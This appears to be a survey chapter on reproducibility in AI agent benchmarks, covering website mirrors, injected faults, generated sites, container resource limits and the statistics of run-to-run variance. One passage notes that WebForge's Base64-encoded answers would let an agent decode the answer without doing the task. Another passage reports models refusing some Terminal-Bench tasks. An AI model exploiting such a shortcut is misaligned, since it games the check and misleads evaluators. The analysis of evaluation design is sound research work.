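*WebHarbor* has 153 website mirrors and 3,518 tasks. Each mirror includes only the pages, products and functions its tasks need, because nobody could copy all of a site like Amazon. Coding agents build the mirror with a local database and images, then try each task and add whatever is missing. People compare the result with the original site and send back a list of faults. Human review matters because, in a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual faults and 14 had features that were broken or too shallow. A finished mirror takes about seven seconds to reset.

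The project involved 57 volunteers over about five months. Each site had two or three reviews of one or two hours each, so the reviews alone took roughly 300 to 900 hours.

To check the mirrors, the team compared the scores of four models on live WebVoyager and on its own copies of the same sites.

| Model | Live sites | Mirrors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
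| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The four models rank in the same order on the mirrors and the live sites, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the gaps between them differ. Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by only 1.7 on the mirrors. The team attributes the higher scores on the mirrors to the absence of drift and blocked access. But outdated tasks alone should hurt all four models about equally, so the uneven gains suggest that some models also handle live websites better, or that the live runs took place under different conditions. On this evidence, mirrors are better for ranking models than for estimating how often a model will succeed on the real web.

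Xie and colleagues automated most of the human work of copying websites. Their system explores a website, records what happens before and after each action, and writes a working copy. A separate agent then checks the copy against the recordings. If the copy is wrong, the system repairs it, and if the recordings are incomplete, it records more from the original site. The recorded model fees averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and the cost of running the browsers.

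The separate checker was useful. The builder had passed its own work in 219 of 229 pairs of reports, but the checker found well-supported faults in 39 of the pairs. Bot detection can still prevent a system from opening the site it needs to copy. Of 85 sites with construction records, 59 passed, while in 15 cases the original site blocked the system.

A comparison of both projects' copies of five sites gave mixed results. The image and text measures below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the original.

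| Measure | WebAnything | *WebHarbor* |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Structural similarity of the images | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text overlap | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

In a blind comparison of 14 page states, human judges preferred the automated copy 12 times and called the other two ties. But the human-reviewed mirrors passed four more tests of actions such as searching or submitting a form. That difference is small, and the text measure is less reliable than the others because the original and the copies ran JavaScript under different conditions. A mirror can look almost perfect and still have a broken search box, so designers need to test appearance and function separately.

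Mirrors also become outdated as the original sites change, and Xie and colleagues have not tested how much work it would take to keep theirs current. This hardly matters for a comparison between two agents, since both face the same old site, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how an agent would do on the current one. Copying a site's text, images and branding may also infringe copyright or trademarks, which could limit what designers can release.

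### Putting the disturbances back

A frozen website usually lacks the pop-ups, slow pages and failed clicks that agents meet on live sites. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests under such stable conditions may overestimate how robust agents are. The higher scores on *WebHarbor*'s mirrors are consistent with this. But scores on live sites can be too low for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a CAPTCHA that stops every agent or a task whose date has passed.

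Designers can answer the objection by adding disturbances to a frozen site under rules that other groups can reuse. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) does this with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message, or hold back the JavaScript that makes its buttons work. A rule determines when this happens, such as on the first visit to a certain address or on every third visit. This requires no changes to the benchmark's code or the agent's.

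The team tested GPT-4o agents on the benchmarks WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, the last of which uses replicas of popular sites. They then added a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, with instruction | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
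| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, with instruction | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

Network errors cut success by 70% or more on every benchmark. On WebVoyager, the instruction recovered nearly all of the loss, so the agent could handle the fault but hadn't tried to. On REAL, the instruction didn't help with network errors at all. A low score on a disturbance test can therefore come from a missing line in the scaffold's prompt as much as from a limit of the model.

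GPT-4o is also an old model that failed most WebArena tasks even without faults, so these drops are a poor guide to current agents. One fault, delayed JavaScript, had almost no effect on WebVoyager because it held up only a few of the many scripts that the live sites load.

Bai and colleagues tested newer models on 149 tasks across ten generated websites. They ran each task once on a clean site and once under each of six disturbances. Scripts checked intermediate steps as well as the final result, so the figures below show the share of checks passed rather than tasks completed. They are averages over eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

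| Condition | Checks passed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 53.9% | |
| Hidden, decoy or scrambled elements in the page's code | 49.9% | −4.0 |
| Clicks and text entries that sometimes fail | 46.2% | −7.7 |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 45.8% | −8.1 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | −10.9 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31.3% | −22.6 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26.2% | −27.7 |

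Human testers passed every check in all seven conditions. Requiring a double click caused the largest drops, but it was also the least realistic change, since few websites do this. Pop-ups and shifting layouts are much more common, and they still lowered the models' scores by 8 to 11 points.

The disturbances also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked fifth on the clean sites but second when a notice explained the double clicks. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to sixth when pop-ups appeared. A ranking from a clean benchmark may not hold on a messier site, even though the ranking on *WebHarbor*'s mirrors matched the one on live sites.

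Designers have to choose a disturbance's trigger carefully to make it repeatable. A pop-up that appears after ten seconds will interrupt a fast agent at a later step than a slow one, but a pop-up that appears on the third page will interrupt both at the same point. Random faults, such as the 35% chance that an action fails in StressWeb, repeat exactly only if the harness uses the same random seed and the agent takes the same actions. A repeatable fault isn't necessarily typical. Kara and colleagues chose their faults based on studies of web failures published between 2005 and 2011, and websites have changed a great deal since then.

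### Does WebForge escape the trade-off?

Yuan and colleagues describe a "benchmark trilemma" in which no existing browser benchmark is realistic, reproducible and scalable at once. Live sites change over time, controlled sites lack the web's usual annoyances, and both take a lot of manual work. Yuan and colleagues claim that WebForge resolves the trilemma by generating websites automatically and then adding the annoyances.

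WebForge uses four agents in turn. The first plans a task, the second builds the website, the third repairs it and adds disturbances, and the fourth tries to solve the task in a browser. In one example, a user wants to hold a wedding on a Saturday in May 2026, when the venue is in one of its two cheaper price bands and the white roses are in full bloom. The tested agent has to read a color-coded calendar and a chart of flowering times, work out that only May 16 fits, and book for 80 guests. A correct booking produces a confirmation code, while a mistake produces a different code that looks just as genuine. The agent can't tell from the code that it made a mistake, but the evaluator can often tell which one it made.

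Scale is the strongest argument for generating tasks automatically. Without human annotation, WebForge produced 1,260 tasks, 934 of which passed the final check. But the checking agent follows a solution the system has already written, so it can confirm that this solution works but isn't designed to find a shortcut or a second valid answer. There were 107 tasks that none of the 14 tested configurations solved, including 15 at the easiest level. Some of those 15 may be faulty rather than hard.

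The way WebForge hides its answers also creates a potential shortcut. The wedding site stores the correct code in Base64, which Yuan and colleagues call encryption, but anyone can decode Base64 without a key. An agent that could open the site's data file could decode the answer without booking anything.

WebForge removes outside drift because each site is a set of files that opens in a browser and needs no server, but it introduces some variation of its own. The wedding site shows an advertisement after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, generated with JavaScript's Math.random(), which cannot be seeded. The advertisement can therefore appear at different steps in two runs of the same agent. A designer could easily fix this by using a seeded generator or tying the advertisement to a particular page. In their comparison of benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues equate reproducibility with a self-contained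 environment, a design feature that does not show how closely repeated scores agree.

Realism is the weakest part of the claim. WebForge borrows layouts, photographs and product details from real websites, so its pages look plausible, but its shops have tens or hundreds of products where a real one may have millions. As evidence that results carry over to the real web, Yuan and colleagues cite another benchmark, drawn from several browsing tests, that ranks the leading models in the same order: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a GPT-5 model. But with three models, the orders would match by chance one time in six, and the two benchmarks tested different versions of GPT-5.

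WebForge therefore reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it, because it gains scale and protection from outside changes by giving up much of what makes real websites difficult. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that static files can't faithfully reproduce prices that change by the second, several people editing one document, or a database that many users write to at once. An evaluator would still need a live site, or a copy with a working server, to test whether an agent can buy concert tickets while other customers are taking the seats.

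## Fluctuation in the evaluator's own machines: memory, time limits and network

Two groups can run the same task files without access to outside websites and still get different scores because their machines differ. This matters most when agents compile programs, install software or train small models.

### How a brief spike ends a task

Evaluators usually run these tasks in containers, often with Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over a group of machines. An evaluator can set two memory values for each container, a *request* and a *limit*. Kubernetes uses the request when picking a machine with enough room, as its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains. According to its *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods*, a container is guaranteed the memory it requests, but the system kills it if it tries to use more than its limit.

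Suppose an evaluator sets both the memory request and the memory limit to 4 GB for a task in which the agent repairs a program. The program normally uses 3 GB, but its test suite needs 4.3 GB for two seconds. The system kills the container and the harness records a failure, even if the repair was correct. With a request of 4 GB and a limit of 12 GB, the container could use spare memory on the machine for those two seconds. The evaluator doesn't reserve this headroom, so it stays available to other containers, but it can run short if many need it at once.

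One reason to set the two amounts equal is that every agent then gets exactly the same memory. Reaching a processor limit is less severe than reaching a memory limit, because the container only slows down, although it may then run out of time.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company set up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its scores did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and allowed it no more, while the leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

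To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reports these results for three of them:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | |
| 3× | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

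Extra memory seems to have mainly prevented crashes up to 3×, and above that to have also helped agents solve more tasks. Between 1× and 3×, errors fell by 3.7 points but scores varied by less than 2, because most of the runs that crashed at 1× were already on the wrong track and would have failed anyway. Above 3×, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of that gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents being able to use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

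Six points is about five of the 89 tasks, and the top models on a benchmark are often separated by less. Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead under 3 points unless both setups are documented and matched. It found an effect in the same direction with other Claude models, though the size varied, and it did not rigorously test other companies' models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, with up to five times the usual memory. Scores rose with each increase in memory, but only by 1.54 points in total. Anthropic gives no significance test. If every problem had a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. The actual error is probably lower, because agents pass or fail many problems consistently, but the evidence is still much weaker than for Terminal-Bench.

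### How a limit changes what a task measures

In the Terminal-Bench task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

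A tight limit therefore favors agents that write efficient code, while a generous one also lets agents that rely on heavy tools succeed. Anthropic considers both abilities worth testing, but a single score doesn't show which one an agent has if the limit is unknown.

The number of processor cores can matter for a similar reason. Many build programs start one job per core they detect, so a container on a large machine may start dozens of jobs and exhaust its memory, while the same container on a laptop starts eight and finishes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fix by the developer Z.ai, which capped the visible cores in a task called caffe-cifar-10. Z.ai reported that its environment repairs across all 89 tasks raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Some of those repairs had nothing to do with resources, such as adding a system package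 whose absence crashed the agent.

If limits affected every model equally, rankings would survive them. To see how much models differ, compare the results of Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran 13 proprietary models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one scaffold, five times with the official memory and time limits and five times without. Six of the models show the range:

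| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarize the gain as roughly 5 to 10 points, but across the 13 models it ranged from 0.7 to 11.9 and averaged 5.6. Each gain has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, so chance could explain the small gains, but less easily the large ones. With the limits in place, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were tied; without them, GPT-5.2 was 8 points ahead.

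Most of the gains came from a few tasks that had repeatedly timed out under the limits. The team removed the memory and time limits together, so its totals can't show how much each change contributed.

### Time, network and task order

The evidence for the remaining influences is uneven.

| Influence | How it can change a score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The agent is too slow for a task it could finish | Measured |
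| Speed of the model service | Slow replies use up the time limit | Observed only |
| Shared network connection | Tasks running side by side slow one another's downloads | Observed only |
| Package registries | A registry refuses downloads after too many requests | Observed and repaired, without a before-and-after comparison |
| Task order | Earlier tasks use up an allowance that later ones need | Affected tasks counted, effect on the total score unknown |

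The best evidence is on time limits. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 68% with the scaffold Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, although different models ran in each. The team then raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original. At the original limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's scaffold Codex than with the basic scaffold Terminus-2, but the longer limit closed this gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

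So the scaffold looked better mostly because it was faster. A company that pays for an agent's time may care about speed, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) says its rankings reflect efficiency as well as ability. It allowed 90 minutes per task, and 79% of its unresolved runs ended at that limit. But how long a run takes also depends on things other than the agent.

The speed of the service that runs the model can also affect an agent's score. Suppose an agent has 15 minutes, and each step takes 6 seconds for the model's reply and 3 seconds for a command, so it can take 100 steps. If the service is busy and replies take 9 seconds, the agent can take only 75 steps, and it will fail a task that needs 80. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because traffic affects the speed of replies, but calls this anecdotal. Gupta and colleagues found in their logs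 that slow replies, failed requests and retries were using up the time limit. They also noticed that tasks running on the same machine shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. Neither group measured how much these delays lowered scores.

An evaluator can check how sensitive a ranking is to the time limit without running the agents again. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents on reasoning problems, re-scores recorded attempts at 17 lower time limits, counting a correct answer as a failure if it arrived after the limit. This works only for limits below the original one, because nobody knows what an agent stopped at the original limit would have done next. It also assumes that an agent would have behaved the same way with less time. Limiting output tokens instead of minutes would remove the effect of slow replies, but would penalize models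 that reason at length.

Agents and graders download software from public servers called package registries, which may limit the number of downloads. A group that runs one task at a time may never notice the limit, but a group that starts hundreds together can reach it within minutes, and the affected tasks then fail whatever the agent does. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. Poolside stored its own copies of all the outside packages for seven Terminal-Bench tasks and added automatic retries elsewhere. Eight SWE-bench tasks call a public testing website that can return errors under heavy load, so Poolside ran a local substitute.

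Some failures were specific to Poolside's sandbox. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench with more programming languages, always failed there because the system didn't report a dropped connection in the way the project's tests required. Poolside changed the check to accept either result.

Poolside averages four runs to reduce noise, but averaging can't remove a difference in setup. It gave each Terminal-Bench task 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and three hours, then compared its models with scores that other companies had published from their own setups. Poolside warns that such scores are hard to reproduce. Given the gains that Anthropic and Gupta et al. measured, a difference of a few points in that comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

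Task order matters on WebArena because its copy of Reddit limits posting. Early tasks can use up the allowance, after which the site refuses further posts. Researchers who re-examined the STeP agent in 2024 found that the limit affected 30 of its 129 Reddit tasks, compared with only 2 for the agent supplied with WebArena. STeP may have been affected more because it got as far as posting more often, in which case the limit penalized the more capable agent.

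Thirty tasks are 3.7% of WebArena's 812, but the effect on STeP's score is unclear, because its logs recorded at least one refused post as a success. Evaluators run their own copy of the site, so they can remove the limit or reset it before each task. Shuffling the tasks would only change which ones fail. Keeping them in a fixed order wouldn't solve the problem either, since a fast agent would still make more posts within the limit's time period than a slow one.

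### What to do with a crashed run

Evaluators must decide how to score crashed runs, just as they must with blocked websites, but they can often repeat a crashed run. If 60 of an agent's 100 attempts pass, 34 fail and 6 crash, its score is 60% if crashes count as failures, 63.8% if the evaluator leaves them out, and between 60% and 66% if the evaluator repeats them.

All three rules are in use. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems for coding agents, reruns attempts interrupted by a failed model request or container crash. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the rule depends on what caused the crash. It excludes interruptions by outside services, but if the agent used too much memory, the grader scores whatever work is left.

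Excluding crashed runs is fair only if they would have passed as often as the rest. Anthropic's results between 1× and 3× suggest that crashed runs would often have failed anyway, so excluding them can inflate an agent's score. Exclusion can also remove a large share of the data. Buchanan and colleagues dropped roughly 27% of attempts as infrastructure errors before analyzing why agents fail. When a run crashes because memory ran out, it is also hard to decide whether the agent or the evaluator is at fault, because the agent started the program that caused the spike but the evaluator left no spare memory.

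### A reserved amount and a higher ceiling

Anthropic recommends that designers specify both a reserved amount for each task and a higher ceiling at which the system kills the container. To choose the ceiling, designers run the benchmark at several multiples of the reserved amount and look for one that prevents most crashes while keeping scores within noise of those at the reserved amount. Anthropic considers 3× reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but expects the right multiple to differ between benchmarks and asks designers to report it.

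Checking that a score difference is within noise is a weak test if designers run too few attempts. With one pass over 89 tasks at each setting, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 7.5 points, so even the 6-point gain from removing the limit would count as noise. Designers should decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept, and run enough attempts to detect it. They should also compare individual tasks, since the average can stay level while one task becomes easier and another harder. Calibrating with several models would also help, because testing only a model that writes lean programs won't reveal a limit that stops others from installing their usual tools.

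Buchanan and colleagues adjusted the limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a rule that requires no agent runs. Contributors had originally set each task's limits based on their own use, and some were too tight. The Terminal-Bench (2026) announcement describes some tasks as overly sensitive to hardware, container, network and security settings. When a limit caused failures, the team generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This rule is hard to dispute, but it guarantees only that the reference solution fits, so an agent with a correct method that needs more resources may still fail.

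Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor capacity and memory for its tasks. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample headroom, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's account, ran the calibration. According to Snorkel AI, which supported the release, testing had shown that agents failed some version 3.0 tasks they were able to do because they had too few resources. The team discovered this only after examining agents' behavior across the whole set of tasks.

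Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit. The Terminal-Bench team reports fewer timeouts and errors than in 3.0, and says that leading models rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit. The release also changed the tasks, so comparing scores from 3.0 and 4.0 would not isolate the effect of the resources.

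Under the new limit, Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and its running times varied widely. The team had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, and doing so might have prevented some of the model's errors. An eight-hour limit also means that an agent that gets stuck can occupy a machine for a whole working day. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) suggests that this may be uncommon, since only 3.8% of its runs reached its five-hour limit.

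Terminal-Bench Challenges, a separate set of very long tasks, goes further and places no restrictions on processor capacity, memory, storage or time (Terminal-Bench, 2026). This avoids an arbitrary limit, but the evaluator's machine still has limits. Agents on these tasks often ran a full test suite, which took more than 20 minutes, when a few selected tests would have been enough. The suite would take longer on a slower machine, so an evaluator with a fixed budget would have to stop the agent earlier in the task.

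## Separating environmental change from run-to-run randomness

Suppose an agent solved 60% of a benchmark's 500 tasks in January, and its successor solves 57% in June. The successor may be worse, a website may have changed, the machines may have less memory, or the drop may be due to chance. An evaluator has to know how much scores vary by chance before attributing the drop to any of the other causes.

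### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one of the more likely ones at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same output.

Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt often produces different outputs, because the scores themselves shift slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation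 to how servers batch requests from different users. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and it depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.

The differences are tiny, but they can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy at temperature 0 also varied with the type and number of GPUs. It recommends using 32-bit numbers to reduce the effect.

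A single changed token can change how an agent approaches a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the agent proposed to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it looked only in the file where it expected the code to be, inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

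Setting the temperature to 0 delays this split but does not prevent it. For the model DeepSWE-preview, it moved the median position of the first difference from token 5 to token 56, but did not make total scores steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer rollouts to vary more, since an early difference has more time to affect the outcome, but they did not test this.

Steady scores don't show that an agent is doing the same thing each time, because different transcripts can get the same grade. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a new configuration appeared to gain 0.300 on one task in a single run, but both configurations scored 0.800 in every repeat. The grader was a fixed set of tests, which gives many different solutions the same score.

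### Four sources of variation

| Source | What varies | How to control or measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Another equally suitable set might be easier or harder for this agent | Compare agents on the same tasks, and use more of them |
| Model | Sampled tokens, batch sizes, silent changes of version | Repeat the run, or self-host one version |
| Environment | Web pages, stored data, replies from outside services | Restore a saved state before each rollout, or replay recorded replies |
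| Machines | Memory, speed, time limits, network | Match the settings, and log crashes and timeouts |

Fixing the random seed controls only part of the second row. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a seed cannot keep a web page from changing or stop an outside service from timing out, so the environment needs its own controls. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs 23 business applications on the evaluator's own machines, locks their versions, settings and starting data, and restores the starting state before every task. After that, most of the remaining variation between runs should come from the model and the machines.

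The choice of tasks matters even for agents that never vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, with no randomness in their answers. B would win every repeat. Yet with another 100 questions of the same kind, A could easily come out ahead, because the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about five. In Wang's terms,

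total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance from repeated attempts

Repeating a run reduces only the second part. That is enough for someone checking a published score on the published tasks, but anyone claiming that one agent is better at repairing software in general has to allow for both.

Testing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the variation caused by the choice of tasks, because the same tasks tend to be hard for similar models. Wang found that randomness between attempts usually contributed more variation than the choice of tasks in these comparisons, so repeating each task can make them considerably more precise.

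If the answer to which model is better depends on the scaffold, repeating runs or adding tasks won't settle it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) scored the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, using 30,859 rollouts from 22 benchmarks. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.94, while rankings of models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the scores for models alone by at most 0.10. The leaderboards rarely repeated a rollout, so Hardy and colleagues could not isolate the randomness between identical runs.

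### The standard deviation of a single run

Suppose the tasks are fixed and nothing outside the agent changes. The agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, so its result on that task is 1 or 0 with variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The score is the sum of *N* such results divided by *N*. If the results are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*²:

variance of the score = (1/*N*²) × Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) = (mean of *p*(1 − *p*)) / *N*

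standard deviation = √(mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails add nothing to the run-to-run standard error, so it is usually smaller than the standard error calculated from the overall score, which also accounts for the choice of tasks.

The individual probabilities are unknown, but two runs are enough to estimate the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) roughly. One run passes a task and the other fails it with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). If 50 of the 500 tasks, or 10%, change verdict between the two runs, the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is about half of that, 0.05, and the standard deviation of one run's score is √(0.05/500) = 0.01, or 1.0 point. The difference between two runs has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is √2 times that, about 1.4 points. Identical agents would differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty. Chance alone could produce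 the three-point fall between January and June, but that would be unusual.

Unstable tasks may be a minority or a large share of a benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Averaging across tasks hides most of this variation. On *Accelerate Bench*, an agent's reward on the same task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9.

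Results for individual tasks give a much better estimate of run-to-run variance than a few total scores do. Wang simulated 100 tasks with five runs each and estimated the variance both ways. The estimates based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual tasks.

### When tasks fail together

The formula assumes that one task's result says nothing about another's. Without that assumption, the variance has a second term:

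variance of the score = (1/*N*²) × [Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + Σ covariance of results *i* and *j*, over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*]

The covariance is positive when two tasks tend to fail in the same runs. Suppose 30 of the 500 tasks download software from the same registry, the agent solves all 30 whenever the registry is up, and the registry is down throughout one run in ten. An outage lowers the score by 6 points, so outages alone produce a standard deviation of 6 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1.8 points. Combined with the original 1.0, the total standard deviation is √(1.0² + 1.8²), or about 2.1 points.

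If each download instead failed independently one time in ten, the average score would fall by the same 0.6 points, but the standard deviation would rise only from 1.0 to 1.05. A benchmark ten times as large, with the same mix of tasks, would cut the independent part to 0.3 points but leave the outage's 1.8 points unchanged. Repeated runs help only if the evaluator spreads them out over time, because five runs on the same afternoon could all hit the same outage.

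When an agent learns from earlier tasks, a failure in one task can affect its results on later ones. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested web agents that save lessons from one task for use in later ones. If a page times out during the tenth task, the agent may lack a lesson it would have used in the fiftieth. Rerunning the tenth task after the others have finished corrects its grade but not the grades of the later tasks. The team therefore reran any task as soon as it noticed a network failure or browser crash, before the agent moved on.

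### What repeated runs have shown

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation of the scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly the median, more than a fifth of the tasks would be expected to switch between pass and fail from one run to another if task results were independent of each other.

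The ranges are larger than the standard deviations because they measure the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two randomly chosen runs would typically differ by about 1.7 points, which is still enough to produce or hide the small improvements many papers report. One run of each scaffold would have been enough to reveal a larger difference, such as the one for the model Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other.

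A *power analysis* calculates how many runs a comparison needs. For a true difference of Δ between two agents whose scores both have standard deviation σ, the number of runs per agent is

*n* ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures are for repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so a gain detected this way might not carry over to other tasks.

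Smaller benchmarks need more repeats. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that improve an agent's prompts, tools or notes by trial and error. Each use of such a method produces a different agent, so σ² in the formula becomes σ² + τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the resulting agents' true scores. In nine papers on these methods, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. Detecting that lead takes about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Detecting a lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs per method. Running each of four methods once on Terminal-Bench would identify the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

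When a benchmark has only one task, run-to-run randomness can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker scaffold had the higher average 28–44% of the time. They estimated that reliably separating the scaffolds would take 39 to 113 runs of each. These estimates come from one task and from differences chosen after the results were in, so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks may need far fewer runs.

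Their design also limited other sources of variation. Every machine ran every combination, so a slow machine could not put just one of them at a disadvantage. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, which rules out grading as an important cause of the spread. But they could not hold the hosted models constant, so changes at the provider may account for some of it.

Hajimiri and colleagues ran each of their web agents three times and counted how many tasks it solved in at least one run and how many it solved in all three. The table shows the results for their plain agent, which has no memory, on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks.

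| Model | Average score | Solved in any of 3 | Solved in all of 3 | Standard deviation of the three scores | Standard deviation expected from the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
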